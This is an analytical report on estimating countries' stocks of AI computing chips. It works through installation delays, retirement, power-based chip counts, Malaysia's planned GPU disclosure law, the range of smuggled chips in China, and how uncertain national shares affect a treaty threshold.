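| Boxed chips at a Malaysian data centre | By October 2025 | Not stated | Malaysia's national stock, but not its installed stock |
| H200s that Nvidia built largely for Chinese customers | August 2026 | About 500,000 | Stock of the country that stored them |
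| H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | Late 2026 | About 600,000 | Hong Kong's stock, if a second source confirms the report |
| AI servers for Malaysian buyers | November 2026 | Not stated | Stock of the country where they are waiting |

The two groups of H200s probably overlap, so an analyst should not add them together. The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026) reports that after the American rule of 19 November, Nvidia told the server makers Dell and Super Micro to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysian buyers. If Nvidia had already sold the chips to the server makers, its revenue includes hardware that appears in no Malaysian record, and a delay of one quarter could become much longer.

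Chips waiting for electricity are harder for outsiders to find, because they have already cleared customs and their owner can store them in its own building without telling anyone.

### The effect of delay

To get from arrivals to the installed stock, an analyst adds up all past quarters:

> installed stock = sum of (arrivals in each quarter × share installed by now × share still in service)

Suppose a country starts the year with 50,000 working H100e and retires 2,000 of them. It receives 10,000, 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 in the four quarters. Its national stock at the end of the year is 118,000. If installation takes three months, the last quarter's 25,000 are not yet running, and the installed stock is 93,000. If it takes six months, the installed stock is 73,000.

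When deliveries grow steadily, there is a shortcut. The chips running today are those that had arrived one delay ago, so

> installed ÷ delivered = 1 ÷ (annual growth factor)^(delay in years)

At the 2.5-fold annual growth in world supply described earlier, and leaving retirements aside, this gives:

| Delay | Installed, as a share of delivered | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 93% | 7% |
| 3 months | 80% | 20% |
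| 6 months | 63% | 37% |
| 9 months | 50% | 50% |
| 12 months | 40% | 60% |

If the world total had reached 32 million H100e by November 2026, as the earlier extrapolation suggests, a three-month delay would mean about 6.5 million were not yet running.

Using one average delay for all chips somewhat overstates the shortfall. If half the chips start running at once and the other half wait a year, the average delay is six months and 70 per cent of the delivered capacity is running. Applying a six-month delay to every chip would give 63 per cent.

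Installation delays also distort national shares, unless they are the same in every country. Suppose country A has received 60 per cent of the world's computing power and country B 40 per cent, and both totals are growing 2.5-fold a year. If both take three months to install their chips, their shares of installed capacity are still 60 and 40 per cent. If B takes nine months while A still takes three, B's share of installed capacity is 30 per cent. An agreement with a 35 per cent threshold would then apply to B if it counted chips received, but not if it counted chips installed.

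The shortfall also depends on how fast a country's deliveries are growing. With a three-month delay, it is 29 per cent if deliveries are growing fourfold a year but only 10 per cent if they are growing 1.5-fold. Subtracting a flat 20 per cent from every country would therefore correct too little where deliveries are growing rapidly and too much where export controls have slowed purchases.

The same error can arise when delays are identical but the sources differ. If an analyst counts American chips from working data centres and Chinese chips from sales and customs records, only the Chinese figure includes chips still waiting to be installed.

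### Failure, retirement and resale

Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, but acknowledges that the exact figure is controversial. Rapid growth makes this disagreement matter little for the world total, as it does for errors in the opening stock. If sales had always grown 2.5-fold a year and every chip lasted exactly three years, retired chips would make up 6 per cent of all the computing power ever sold. If every chip lasted six years, they would make up 0.4 per cent, a difference smaller than the effect of a one-month delay in installation.

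If a country's purchases had grown only 1.5-fold a year, retired chips would make up 30 per cent of all the chips it had bought, assuming a three-year life, or 9 per cent assuming a six-year life. An analyst estimating such a country's stock needs evidence of which old chips still run, such as recent listings offering them for rent.

Failures remove a smaller share of a fast-growing stock because its chips are younger on average. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the average unit of computing power is only about 1.1 years old. Even if 5 per cent of chips failed for good each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, about 5 per cent of the total would be lost. At 1.5-fold growth, the average age is 2.5 years and the loss is 11 per cent. Replacement chips can also lead an analyst to overcount, because they are recorded as imports but only restore the stock to its earlier level.

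There is little direct evidence of accelerator retirement. An older table from Epoch AI, which ends in 2024, shows the computing power of Nvidia's Volta chips, introduced in 2017, falling by about a quarter between 2022 and late 2023. Cumulative sales cannot fall, so the table must allow for retirement, though the decline probably reflects an assumed lifetime more than a count of scrapped chips. Epoch AI also finds that older generations contribute less than half of Nvidia's total computing power about four years after their introduction. This can happen even if no chips are scrapped, because newer generations add so much capacity.

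Owners may also remove chips that still work. A B200 in Nvidia's 72-chip rack does 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100 for about 1.7 times the power, so a company short of electricity has a reason to replace its H100s. The old chips leave the national stock only if the company scraps them or sells them abroad.

Estimates based on trade values can easily undercount second-hand exports. If an exporter declares used H100s at $10,000 each, an analyst who divides by the typical new price of $28,200 will count about one chip for every three exported. Chips that move between sites in the same country will appear twice in a list of data centres until someone updates the old site's entry.

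Legal restrictions can also take chips out of use. On 24 November 2026 the United States added Megaspeed and six related entities to its trade blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. Malaysia's trade ministry then had its investment agency tell data-centre operators not to host the seven entities, lease them space or provide them with services. If the entities have accelerators in rented Malaysian space, the operators may have to switch them off. The chips would then no longer count as installed, but would remain in Malaysia's national stock until somebody moved them abroad.

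### Counting chips from electricity

Electricity provides a check that doesn't depend on sales or customs records:

> accelerators = site power ÷ (PUE × power per chip × allowance for other equipment)

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power used by the whole site divided by the power used by its computing equipment. The rest of the site's power goes mainly to cooling. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others. The allowance for other equipment covers ordinary processors, memory and networking.

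Epoch AI has, for example, six estimates of the power of each building at OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Suppose that one building contains only B200s in Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

1. Dividing 147 megawatts by a PUE of 1.4 leaves 105 megawatts for computing equipment.
2. Each chip can draw up to 1,200 watts. Multiplying by 1.74 for other equipment gives 2.09 kilowatts per chip.
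3. Dividing 105 megawatts by 2.09 kilowatts gives about 50,000 chips, or 126,000 H100e.

The lowest and highest power estimates give 47,500 and 65,000 chips, and a PUE of 1.2 would give 59,000. The chip model affects computing capacity more. If the building held H100s, which draw 700 watts each, it would have room for 74,000 of them, using Pilz and colleagues' multiplier of 2.03 for other equipment. That would be 74,000 H100e, 41 per cent less computing power than with B200s.

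Epoch AI derived some of the six estimates from the number of chips, so those estimates are not an independent check on the chip count. That check has to use other evidence, such as the substations, gas turbines or cooling equipment.

Cooling equipment is often visible from above. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans in satellite images, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that to estimate the computers' power use. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit implies almost exactly the same figure.

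Estimates for most sites are less certain. Epoch AI expects its estimate of the electricity demand from computing to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Its estimates fall between 77 and 118 per cent of the available reference values, but it had adjusted the model partly to fit those values, so the match somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause large errors. When Epoch AI treated the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as evaporative cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious external fans but can each hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

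Building and air-quality permits can help. American authorities generally require an air-quality permit for diesel backup generators, and the application gives their number and capacity. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, but at the largest AI data centres backup capacity is increasingly below peak demand. Permits also describe plans, which can change. Microsoft paused construction of the second phase at Fairwater in January 2025, so an analyst who relied on the original schedule would have counted chips too early.

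The estimate for Huawei's Horinger site depends heavily on which chips are assumed. Epoch AI estimates that the site's computing equipment draws 170 megawatts and provides 81,000 H100e, using Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. An analyst who assumed B200s would get about 203,000 H100e from the same power. The estimate also assumes that only about 76 per cent of the rack space is in use, a figure reported for the whole Horinger New Area rather than for Huawei's site. If every rack were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100e.

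### How much the known sites cover

Adding up known sites can give a minimum for a country's installed stock if the estimate for each site is sound. Epoch AI's database of large data centres covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100e at launch, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. That was about a sixth of the 15 million H100e delivered worldwide. If accelerators started running three months after delivery, only about 12 million H100e would have been running, and the 13 sites would have had 21 per cent of installed capacity.

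Coverage has since improved much. In September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By 3 December Epoch AI put the share at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent, so even the number of chips missing from the database is very uncertain.

Epoch AI's list is more likely to miss some kinds of site than others. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, although Epoch AI accepts smaller sites elsewhere to balance the coverage. It generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and it acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts may be missing. A site just under 100 megawatts could still hold about 34,000 B200s, at the power per chip used for Abilene.

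Coverage of China is especially weak. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. If the United States had 15 million H100e and China had 3 million, a list that included 60 per cent of American capacity but only 25 per cent of Chinese capacity would show 9 million and 0.75 million, a ratio of 12 to 1 instead of the true 5 to 1. Scaling both figures up by the same factor would not correct the ratio.

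Site lists are more useful for testing a national total than for calculating shares. If a country's known data centres hold more chips than its recorded production and imports allow, some chips must have arrived without a correct record, or the site estimates are too high. If they hold fewer, the explanation is less clear. For example, Horinger's 81,000 H100e equals 15 per cent of the computing power Huawei is estimated to have supplied in 2025. The rest could be in other data centres or in storage, or the production estimate could be too high.

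The test also works only if the two figures come from separate evidence. Epoch AI notes that it based its estimate of xAI's chips on its analysis of xAI's data centres, and its estimate of Amazon's chips partly on its analysis of Amazon's data centres. Comparing either estimate with the same data centres would not independently check it.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Analysts may soon be able to get figures for GPU imports and electricity use from data centre operators in Malaysia. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a disclosure plan on 12 November 2026, but reports differ on how firm it is. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* reports that the government will put the requirement into law, whereas *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the government is considering such a law.

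The more cautious description is closer to the legal position. The Digital Ministry is still drafting its data-centre bill and expects it to reach Parliament in 2027, subject to government approval, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. Johari has also said the requirement will cover only GPUs subject to American export controls.

Malaysia's government may already be able to get the electricity figures. Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, notes that a law in force since January 2025 lets the country's Energy Commission regulate any organisation that uses more than 6,000 megawatt-hours a year. That is an average of about 0.7 megawatts, roughly what 400 H100s and their supporting equipment could draw at full load. Almost every data centre large enough to affect a national estimate would exceed the threshold.

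Analysts need figures for the electricity that sites actually use, because the amount planned or reserved can be far higher. Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to The Straits Times. At the power per chip used for Abilene, that could support 8 million B200s, or 20 million H100e, which is as much as the world had in May 2026. The 275,000 Nvidia accelerators that Malaysia reportedly imported in 2024 and 2025 would need at most about 800 megawatts. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* reports that only 55 of the 117 approved projects were operating in November.

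Malaysian officials use the term "phantom demand" for the gap between the power data centres request and the power they use. W.Media's *Malaysia tightens rules to prevent ‘phantom’ power demand by data centers* reports that operators must now declare their demand year by year. The government also plans to charge operators for capacity they reserve but do not use, which should bring reservations closer to real consumption.

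Comparing imports with metered electricity use could reveal large discrepancies. Suppose an operator declares 20,000 H200s. At full load, including the other equipment and assuming a PUE of 1.4, the site would need about 40 megawatts. If it is drawing only 5 megawatts six months later, most of the chips are in storage, switched off, broken or gone, and officials have a good reason to visit. Johari has said that some companies rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then re-exported them. This kind of comparison might have exposed them.

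Smaller discrepancies would be much harder to interpret. Pilz and colleagues found that the peak power of supercomputers was on average 1.5 times their average power, so the 20,000 chips might normally draw about 27 megawatts. But 13,300 chips running at full load would draw the same amount, so a third of the chips could be missing without it being obvious from the meter readings. The gap alleged at Megaspeed is only slightly larger than that, at 37 per cent of its imports.

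Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* calls it "virtually impossible" to determine the number of accelerators accurately from power alone. That is a fair objection, but the government could still use power data to choose which sites to inspect. Officials would also have to allow for the delay between import and installation. If Nvidia's halt continues, Malaysia's imports could fall while its electricity use keeps rising, because operators are still installing chips that arrived earlier.

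High electricity use would not prove that the declared chips were still there. The meter also records power used by ordinary servers and any accelerators outside American export controls, which operators would not have to declare. Someone could remove the controlled chips and run other machines in their place.

It is also hard to decide who must report. In many data centres the operator provides the building and power, while a tenant owns the chips. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) that such operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power, and that confidentiality agreements bind most of them. If a tenant imported the chips itself, the operator may not know how many arrived, so the law would need to also require the tenant to report.

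According to Tom's Hardware, Johari did not say whether operators would have to give chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites. The model is essential for the comparison, because 10,000 H200s would need about 20 megawatts at full load and 10,000 B200s in Nvidia's racks about 29. Serial numbers would let an inspector check that the chips in a building are the ones its owner imported. Operators would also need to declare the chips they already have, because a register of new imports alone would leave out everything that reached Malaysia before the law.

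## Combining the records into a national estimate

Each kind of record covers part of a chip's journey from factory to data centre, and the parts overlap. An analyst who combines them has to work in an order that counts every chip once:

1. Choose the date, the territory, the chips that qualify and the unit.
2. Estimate the world total on that date from the designers' sales.
3. Divide the total between countries according to their retained imports and domestic production.
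4. Move diverted chips from the country on the papers to the country they reached.
5. If the question is about working machines, subtract the chips that are not yet running.
6. Adjust the national figures until they add up to the world total.
7. Carry the uncertainties through with a Monte Carlo simulation, and publish the spread of the results.

The date in step 1 needs more care than it usually gets, because world supply is growing fast. Dividing a country's December figure by a world figure for the following March makes the country's share about a fifth too small. The choice of territory can matter as much. For example, the 600,000 H200s that Nvidia was reportedly storing in Hong Kong in November 2026 count towards China's stock only if "China" includes Hong Kong.

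### Making the countries add up

Steps 3 and 4 rarely produce national figures that sum to the world total, because the figures come from different records. Suppose the world holds 20 million H100e, but the national estimates sum to 21.4 million. The table, in millions of H100e, shows two ways to remove the excess. "Typical error" is the standard deviation of each estimate.

| | First estimate | Typical error | Scaled equally | Adjusted by error |
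|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.0 | 1.0 | 14.02 | 14.30 |
| China | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.24 | 2.15 |
| All other countries | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.74 | 3.55 |
| Total | 21.4 | | 20.00 | 20.00 |

Equal scaling multiplies every estimate by 20 ÷ 21.4. It is the right method if one mistake inflated them all, such as an assumed server price that was too low. If the errors have separate causes, the least certain estimates should change most for their size:

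> adjusted estimate = first estimate + (world total − sum of first estimates) × (country's error² ÷ sum of all countries' errors²)

Under this rule China's figure falls by 10 per cent and the American one by 5 per cent.

The world total is also uncertain. Epoch AI's model missed Nvidia's own figures for 2025 by 7 per cent, which on 20 million would be about 1.4 million. If the analyst treats the world total as a fourth uncertain figure, with a typical error of 1.5 million, the total rises to 20.7 million, which accounts for about half of the discrepancy, and the estimate for China falls only to 2.28 million. In either case, chips in transit need their own row, or the adjustment will count them in countries they have not reached.

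### Errors that countries share

When an analyst adds country estimates together, errors with separate causes partly offset each other because some estimates are too high and others too low. If ten countries have a million H100e each, and each estimate has a typical error of 20 per cent, independent errors give the total a typical error of about 630,000, or 6 per cent. But if all ten estimates rest on the same wrong server price, they are all wrong in the same direction, and the total is off by 2 million, or 20 per cent. Adding more countries would not reduce that percentage.

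An error that changes every country's estimate by the same percentage does not affect their shares, but few errors are so even. Amazon's disclosure about Trainium2 led Epoch AI to cut its world estimate of 15 million H100e by 730,000, and most of the chips removed had presumably been in the United States. If a country had 1.5 million H100e, its share would have risen from 10.0 to 10.5 per cent even though its own stock had not changed. A mistake about Blackwell prices would also affect countries unevenly, because American companies buy far more Blackwells than Chinese companies can.

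The simulation in step 7 has to reproduce these links. As with diverted chips, the program should draw the server price once in each run and use it for every country. If it draws a new price for each country, it treats one shared error as ten separate ones, and the range for any group of countries will be too narrow.

### Epoch AI's estimate from customs records

The fullest attempt to date is Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports database, which Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced on 27 October 2026. It combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

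Epoch AI's method relies on companies packaging nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. Chips packaged there must be exported before they can be used elsewhere, so Taiwan's exports are a natural starting point.

Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, puts the United States' share of new computing power at 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year, about a quarter of all the computing power supplied by June 2026 had arrived by the end of 2024, 38 per cent arrived in 2025 and 37 per cent in the first half of 2026. Weighting the yearly shares by these proportions gives a cumulative US share of 71.5 per cent, which fits Epoch AI's total.

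Both of these reports also say that China received 18 per cent of the world's chips by number. Epoch AI's own summaries give only shares of computing power, so the 18 per cent comes only from press reports, and 何 may not be fully reliable, since the article describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington. The figure is still plausible. Together with a 10 per cent share of computing power, it implies that the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Epoch AI's estimates of legal, domestic and smuggled supply from 2022 to 2025 give about 0.5 H100e per chip in China, so both shares can be right only if the world average is about 0.9. The chips Nvidia sold in late 2024 averaged 1.1, and Amazon's Trainium2, at about 0.7, would lower the world average.

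An estimate built this way measures supply since 2022 rather than the stock, so it leaves out older chips and does not subtract scrapped ones. It also includes hardware that is still in its boxes. Unless Epoch AI corrects for diversion, Malaysia's total includes servers that went on to China without a truthful export record. China's share may already include some of these servers too, since the Malaysian gap that Juniewicz found suggests that Chinese customs recorded their arrival. An analyst should therefore not add the whole smuggling estimate to China's share.

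### China at the end of 2025

Another way to estimate China's stock is to add legal imports, domestic production and smuggled chips. In its smuggling study, Epoch AI puts publicly alleged smuggling at almost 300,000 H100e, or roughly a quarter of what China had legally imported or made at home by the end of 2025. That implies about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production. Epoch AI also describes its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e as roughly a third of China's total, which implies about 1.3 million from the same two sources.

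Sales records support a number of about this size. ChinaTalk lists the chips that China bought openly, mostly from Epoch AI's data.

| Chip | Period of legal sale | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | To October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | To October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | To April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
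| AMD MI250X and MI308X | Various | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Total | | 1,966,000 | 463,000 |

ChinaTalk's 90 per cent range for the total is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. Huawei and Cambricon supplied about 560,000 in 2025, which brings the sum to just over a million. Chinese production before 2025 could account for most of the rest. The A100s are the oldest chips here, but scrapping all of them would reduce China's total by only about 3 per cent.

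Adding Epoch AI's range for smuggling, which comes from criminal cases and black-market reporting, gives the following totals in millions of H100e.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic production | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.60 |
| Total | 1.49 | 1.86 | 2.80 |
| Smuggled share of total | 19% | 35% | 57% |

China therefore had between roughly 1.5 million and 2.8 million H100e, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from smuggling. The range for smuggled chips is 1.31 million wide, compared with 175,000 for legal imports and 170,000 for Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production in 2025. Independent uncertainties combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the combined range is about 1.33 million wide.

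The US Commerce Department's estimate for Huawei is much lower than Epoch AI's narrow range. Extending that range down to 155,000 H100e to allow for the difference makes it 465,000 wide. The combined range then widens to 1.4 million, and smuggling still accounts for 87 per cent of the variance. A good measurement of the fraction of smuggling that investigators detect would therefore change this estimate a great deal, while better customs work on legal imports would hardly affect it.

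China's licensed H200s do not belong in the total, because the first large deliveries came eight months after the end of 2025.

Calculating China's share from its 1.86 million H100e requires a world total for the same date, but published totals differ. Epoch AI's January 2026 release gave more than 15 million H100e. Its April study equates 660,000 H100e with roughly 3 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, which implies about 22 million, and ChinaTalk quoted 20 million that same month. The January figure may well have excluded the last quarter's sales. China's share was about 9 per cent if the world total was 20 million, or about 12 per cent if it was 15 million.

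### What the other estimates count

Published estimates for China look further apart than they are, because they answer different questions.

| Estimate | What it counts | Date or period | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Chips that Chinese customers own, without smuggled ones | End of 2025 | Just over 5% of the world |
| Sum of parts, above | Chips in China, including smuggled ones | End of 2025 | 1.5 to 2.8 million H100e |
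| Epoch AI, chip imports | Chips that arrived in China or that China made | 2022 to June 2026 | About 10% of world supply |
| Pilz and colleagues | Known AI supercomputers in China | March 2025 | 15% of known performance |
| ChinaTalk, supply side | Chips in China plus chips rented abroad | April 2026 | 2.8 million H100e (1.8 to 4.8 million) |
| ChinaTalk, demand side | Chips that Chinese AI work would need | April 2026 | 2.8 million H100e |

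The ownership figure comes from a database that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) announced in April. It divides the chips in the sales database among the largest American cloud companies, xAI and Chinese customers. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) describes the ownership database's sources as company disclosures and estimates from outside analysts.

China's share in that database agrees well with the sum of the parts. The 1.2 million H100e of legal and domestic chips is 6 per cent of 20 million, close to "just over 5". Adding the 3 per cent that Epoch AI attributes to smuggling gives a little over 8 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent from the import data. Rounding or the extra six months in the import data could explain the remaining gap of a point or two, which is about 300,000 H100e. The comparison is also some evidence that the import share already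 includes most of the diverted hardware, because legal and domestic chips alone fall well short of that share.

The ownership database cannot replace the import data for other countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Almost the same share was located in the United States, but the two figures cover different sets of chips. A Microsoft data centre in Johor counts only towards the five companies' share, while a Texas site owned by CoreWeave, a smaller American cloud company, counts only towards the United States' share.

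It is hard to determine where much of the hardware outside the five companies is located. Epoch AI thinks the most important group of other owners is probably specialist AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity. Projects supported by governments outside the United States, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", made up around 15 per cent of its AI sales in 2025. Companies own most of these projects too, so the "sovereign" label does not reliably show who holds the chips.

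Pilz and colleagues' estimate of 15 per cent for China's share comes from an older sample that covered at most a fifth of the world's capacity. If the sample included a larger fraction of Chinese systems than of others, the estimate would be too high. It is better evidence of how the countries rank than of how far apart they are.

### Capacity rented abroad

ChinaTalk's supply-side figure of 2.8 million H100e is about a million above the midpoint of the sum of parts, and rented chips account for the difference. In April 2026, ChinaTalk put rented capacity at more than a third of the total. Subtracting a third leaves at most 1.87 million H100e inside China, almost exactly the 1.86 million calculated above.

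The two totals agree more closely than their components do. ChinaTalk took its figure for legal imports from Epoch AI, so the totals share that part. For smuggling, ChinaTalk used a median of 452,000 H100e, about 210,000 below Epoch AI's. For domestic production, ChinaTalk's figures allow for as much as 950,000 H100e, while Epoch AI's imply about 740,000. These two differences nearly cancel in the total.

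The size of the rented pool is even less certain. On 17 November 2026, ChinaTalk described the pool as two-fifths of China's computing power, but about a week later it published a new model that gave roughly a fifth. With a total of 2.8 million H100e, the pool would be 1.12 million H100e by the first estimate and about 560,000 by the second.

The rented share fell because the new model includes far more capacity overall, not because Chinese companies had given up half of their rented chips. ChinaTalk puts the rented clusters at about 1.2 million H100e in November, more than a third of April's total. If 1.2 million is a fifth, China's total is about 6 million H100e, of which about 4.8 million is in China. ChinaTalk calls its new numbers illustrative.

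The estimate of 4.8 million may be consistent with Epoch AI's figures, depending on the date of Epoch AI's world total of 20 million H100e. If that was the total at the end of 2025, the world had about 48 million by November 2026, and a tenth of that is 4.8 million. If it was the total in May 2026, the world had about 32 million by November, and a tenth is 3.2 million. The end of 2025 looks more likely, because ChinaTalk was already quoting the 20 million in April and Epoch AI's smuggling study implies about 22 million for the end of 2025.

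Power figures offer another check on the rented pool. SemiAnalysis predicted that overseas leasing by the largest Chinese cloud companies would double to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, so it was presumably just under 2 gigawatts at the time of the forecast. Using the power per chip from the previous section, 2 gigawatts would run about 1 million H100e if every chip was an H100 and 1.7 million if every chip was a B200. ChinaTalk's 1.2 million is within that range but nearer the H100 end. That is a little surprising because companies built most of these clusters in 2025 and 2026, though some of the leased power may not have had chips yet.

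All of this capacity counts towards the national stock of the country where it is located. Sites in Johor and Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026, according to ChinaTalk's reading of Epoch AI's data. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, have about 94 per cent of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Malaysia had reportedly imported 275,000 Nvidia accelerators in the previous two years, or at most 690,000 H100e if all of them were B200s. Its stock may therefore have doubled in ten months, and an estimate for the end of 2025 is already badly out of date.

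The same 700,000 also casts doubt on ChinaTalk's April estimate. If these sites are part of the 1.2 million, the whole rented pool was only about 500,000 H100e in January 2026, whereas ChinaTalk's figure of more than a third of 2.8 million comes to over 930,000. Either Chinese companies rented a lot of other capacity that they have since given up, or the April figure was too high.

### ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate

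In April, ChinaTalk published two estimates by two writers who say they did not compare results until both had finished. One writer counted chips for the supply-side article, while the other, for the demand-side article, counted the work that Chinese AI systems do and calculated how many chips it would require. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, and the supply-side article suggests that this agreement may mean the researchers are on the right track.

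The demand-side calculation runs as follows:

1. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation, surveillance and other uses of finished models need 237,000 H100e running continuously. The largest item, business use, is about 50,000, on the assumption that Chinese companies use about 40 per cent as much as American ones.
2. Deployed chips do useful work about 55 per cent of the time, so the load needs 431,000 H100e.
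3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. This starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raised by half because the writer suspects that laboratories understate their use. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80 per cent, they need 128,000 H100e.
4. The sum is about 558,000 H100e. Only 20 per cent of China's chips are operating at any moment, so the full stock is 558,000 ÷ 0.2, or 2.8 million.

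The last step divides the result by 20 per cent, which multiplies it by five. ChinaTalk bases the 20 per cent figure on conversations and on the range others commonly propose, and considers 10 to 30 per cent plausible.

| Share of chips operating | Implied stock, millions of H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 |
| 15% | 3.7 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 25% | 2.2 |
| 30% | 1.9 |

ChinaTalk says that a change of one percentage point changes the estimate by about 186,000 H100e. That is the average over the whole range. One point changes the estimate by about 140,000 H100e near 20 per cent and about 500,000 near 10 per cent.

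It is also unclear what the 20 per cent refers to. If it is the share of capacity doing useful work at a given moment, the calculation allows for idle time twice, because steps 2 and 3 have already added chips to cover it. The actual load is 237,000 H100e for finished models and, averaged over the year, 34,000 for training. Dividing their sum by 20 per cent gives 1.36 million, half of ChinaTalk's figure. If the 20 per cent is instead the share of chips that companies have deployed, four-fifths of China's accelerators are in reserve, in transit or waiting. Installation delays cannot explain so many, because even if China's supply were growing 2.5-fold a year, companies would have to take 21 months to install each chip.

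The agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence, because the demand-side method could match any supply-side result between 1.9 million and 5.6 million using a utilisation value within ChinaTalk's own range of 10 to 30 per cent. That covers nearly all of the supply-side range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Even if the two estimates were fully independent, utilisation were the only uncertain input to the demand-side method, and 10 to 30 per cent were a 90 per cent range, combining them would narrow the range only to about 1.9 million to 4 million.

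Two such uncertain estimates would also come within 4 per cent of each other only about 7 per cent of the time, even if neither method was biased, so the closeness of the match was luck. The demand-side article partly concedes this when it says that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The exercise still makes a total of half a million or of 20 million very hard to believe, because no reasonable workload fits either. But it can't help choose between 2 million and 4 million, which is what people argue about.

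### National shares as a legal threshold

An agreement might take effect once states with a certain share of the world's AI computing capacity have joined. The Paris Agreement on climate change used a similar rule for greenhouse gas emissions, with a threshold of 55 per cent. Whether an estimate is good enough for such a rule depends on where the threshold is.

Suppose that only the United States and China have joined, and that the world has 20 million H100e, of which 72 per cent, or 14.4 million, are in the United States. China's total is the low, middle or high estimate from the sum of parts. Smuggled chips are subtracted from other countries' totals, so the American figure is the same in all three cases.

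| China's stock, millions of H100e | Combined share | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49 | 79.5% | Met | Not met |
| 1.86 | 81.3% | Met | Met |
| 2.80 | 86.0% | Met | Met |

With a threshold of 50 per cent, the uncertainty about China doesn't affect the outcome, because the United States passes the threshold alone. The outcome would change only if an analyst had wrongly placed more than 4.4 million H100e in the United States, nearly seven times Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling to China. All other countries together have 28 per cent, so they could not reach the threshold without the United States.

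With an 80 per cent threshold, whether the agreement is in force depends on how many chips were smuggled into China. China must have at least 1.6 million H100e to meet the threshold, so at least 400,000 must have arrived illegally. If the smuggling estimate follows a lognormal distribution, there is about a one in six chance that the true number is below 400,000. Allowing for a typical error of 2 percentage points in the American share raises the chance of missing the threshold to more than one in four. No court could determine from the existing records whether the threshold had been met, and China would have to decide whether to prove its own smuggling to bring the agreement into force.

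Using the same date for both countries could reverse the result. The American share of 72 per cent covers supply up to June 2026, whereas China's figures are for the end of 2025. The yearly shares that Banyan Hill reports imply an American share of about 68 per cent at the end of 2025. In the middle case, the two countries together would have had 77 per cent at that date, which is below the 80 per cent threshold.

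Changing the unit has a similar effect. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that Blackwell chips make up half of the world's 8-bit capacity but 73 per cent of its capacity on Epoch AI's inference index. Each unit of Blackwell 8-bit capacity therefore counts for about 1.5 times the world average on the index, and each unit of other capacity for about 0.5 times. If Blackwells provide a fifth of China's capacity, roughly what Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply, a 10 per cent share in H100e becomes about 7 per cent on the index. The true fall may be smaller, because this calculation treats all older chips alike and so undervalues the H20, which has fast memory. Capacity also grew 4.6-fold in a year on the index, compared with 2.6-fold in 8-bit operations, so shares on the index could shift faster.

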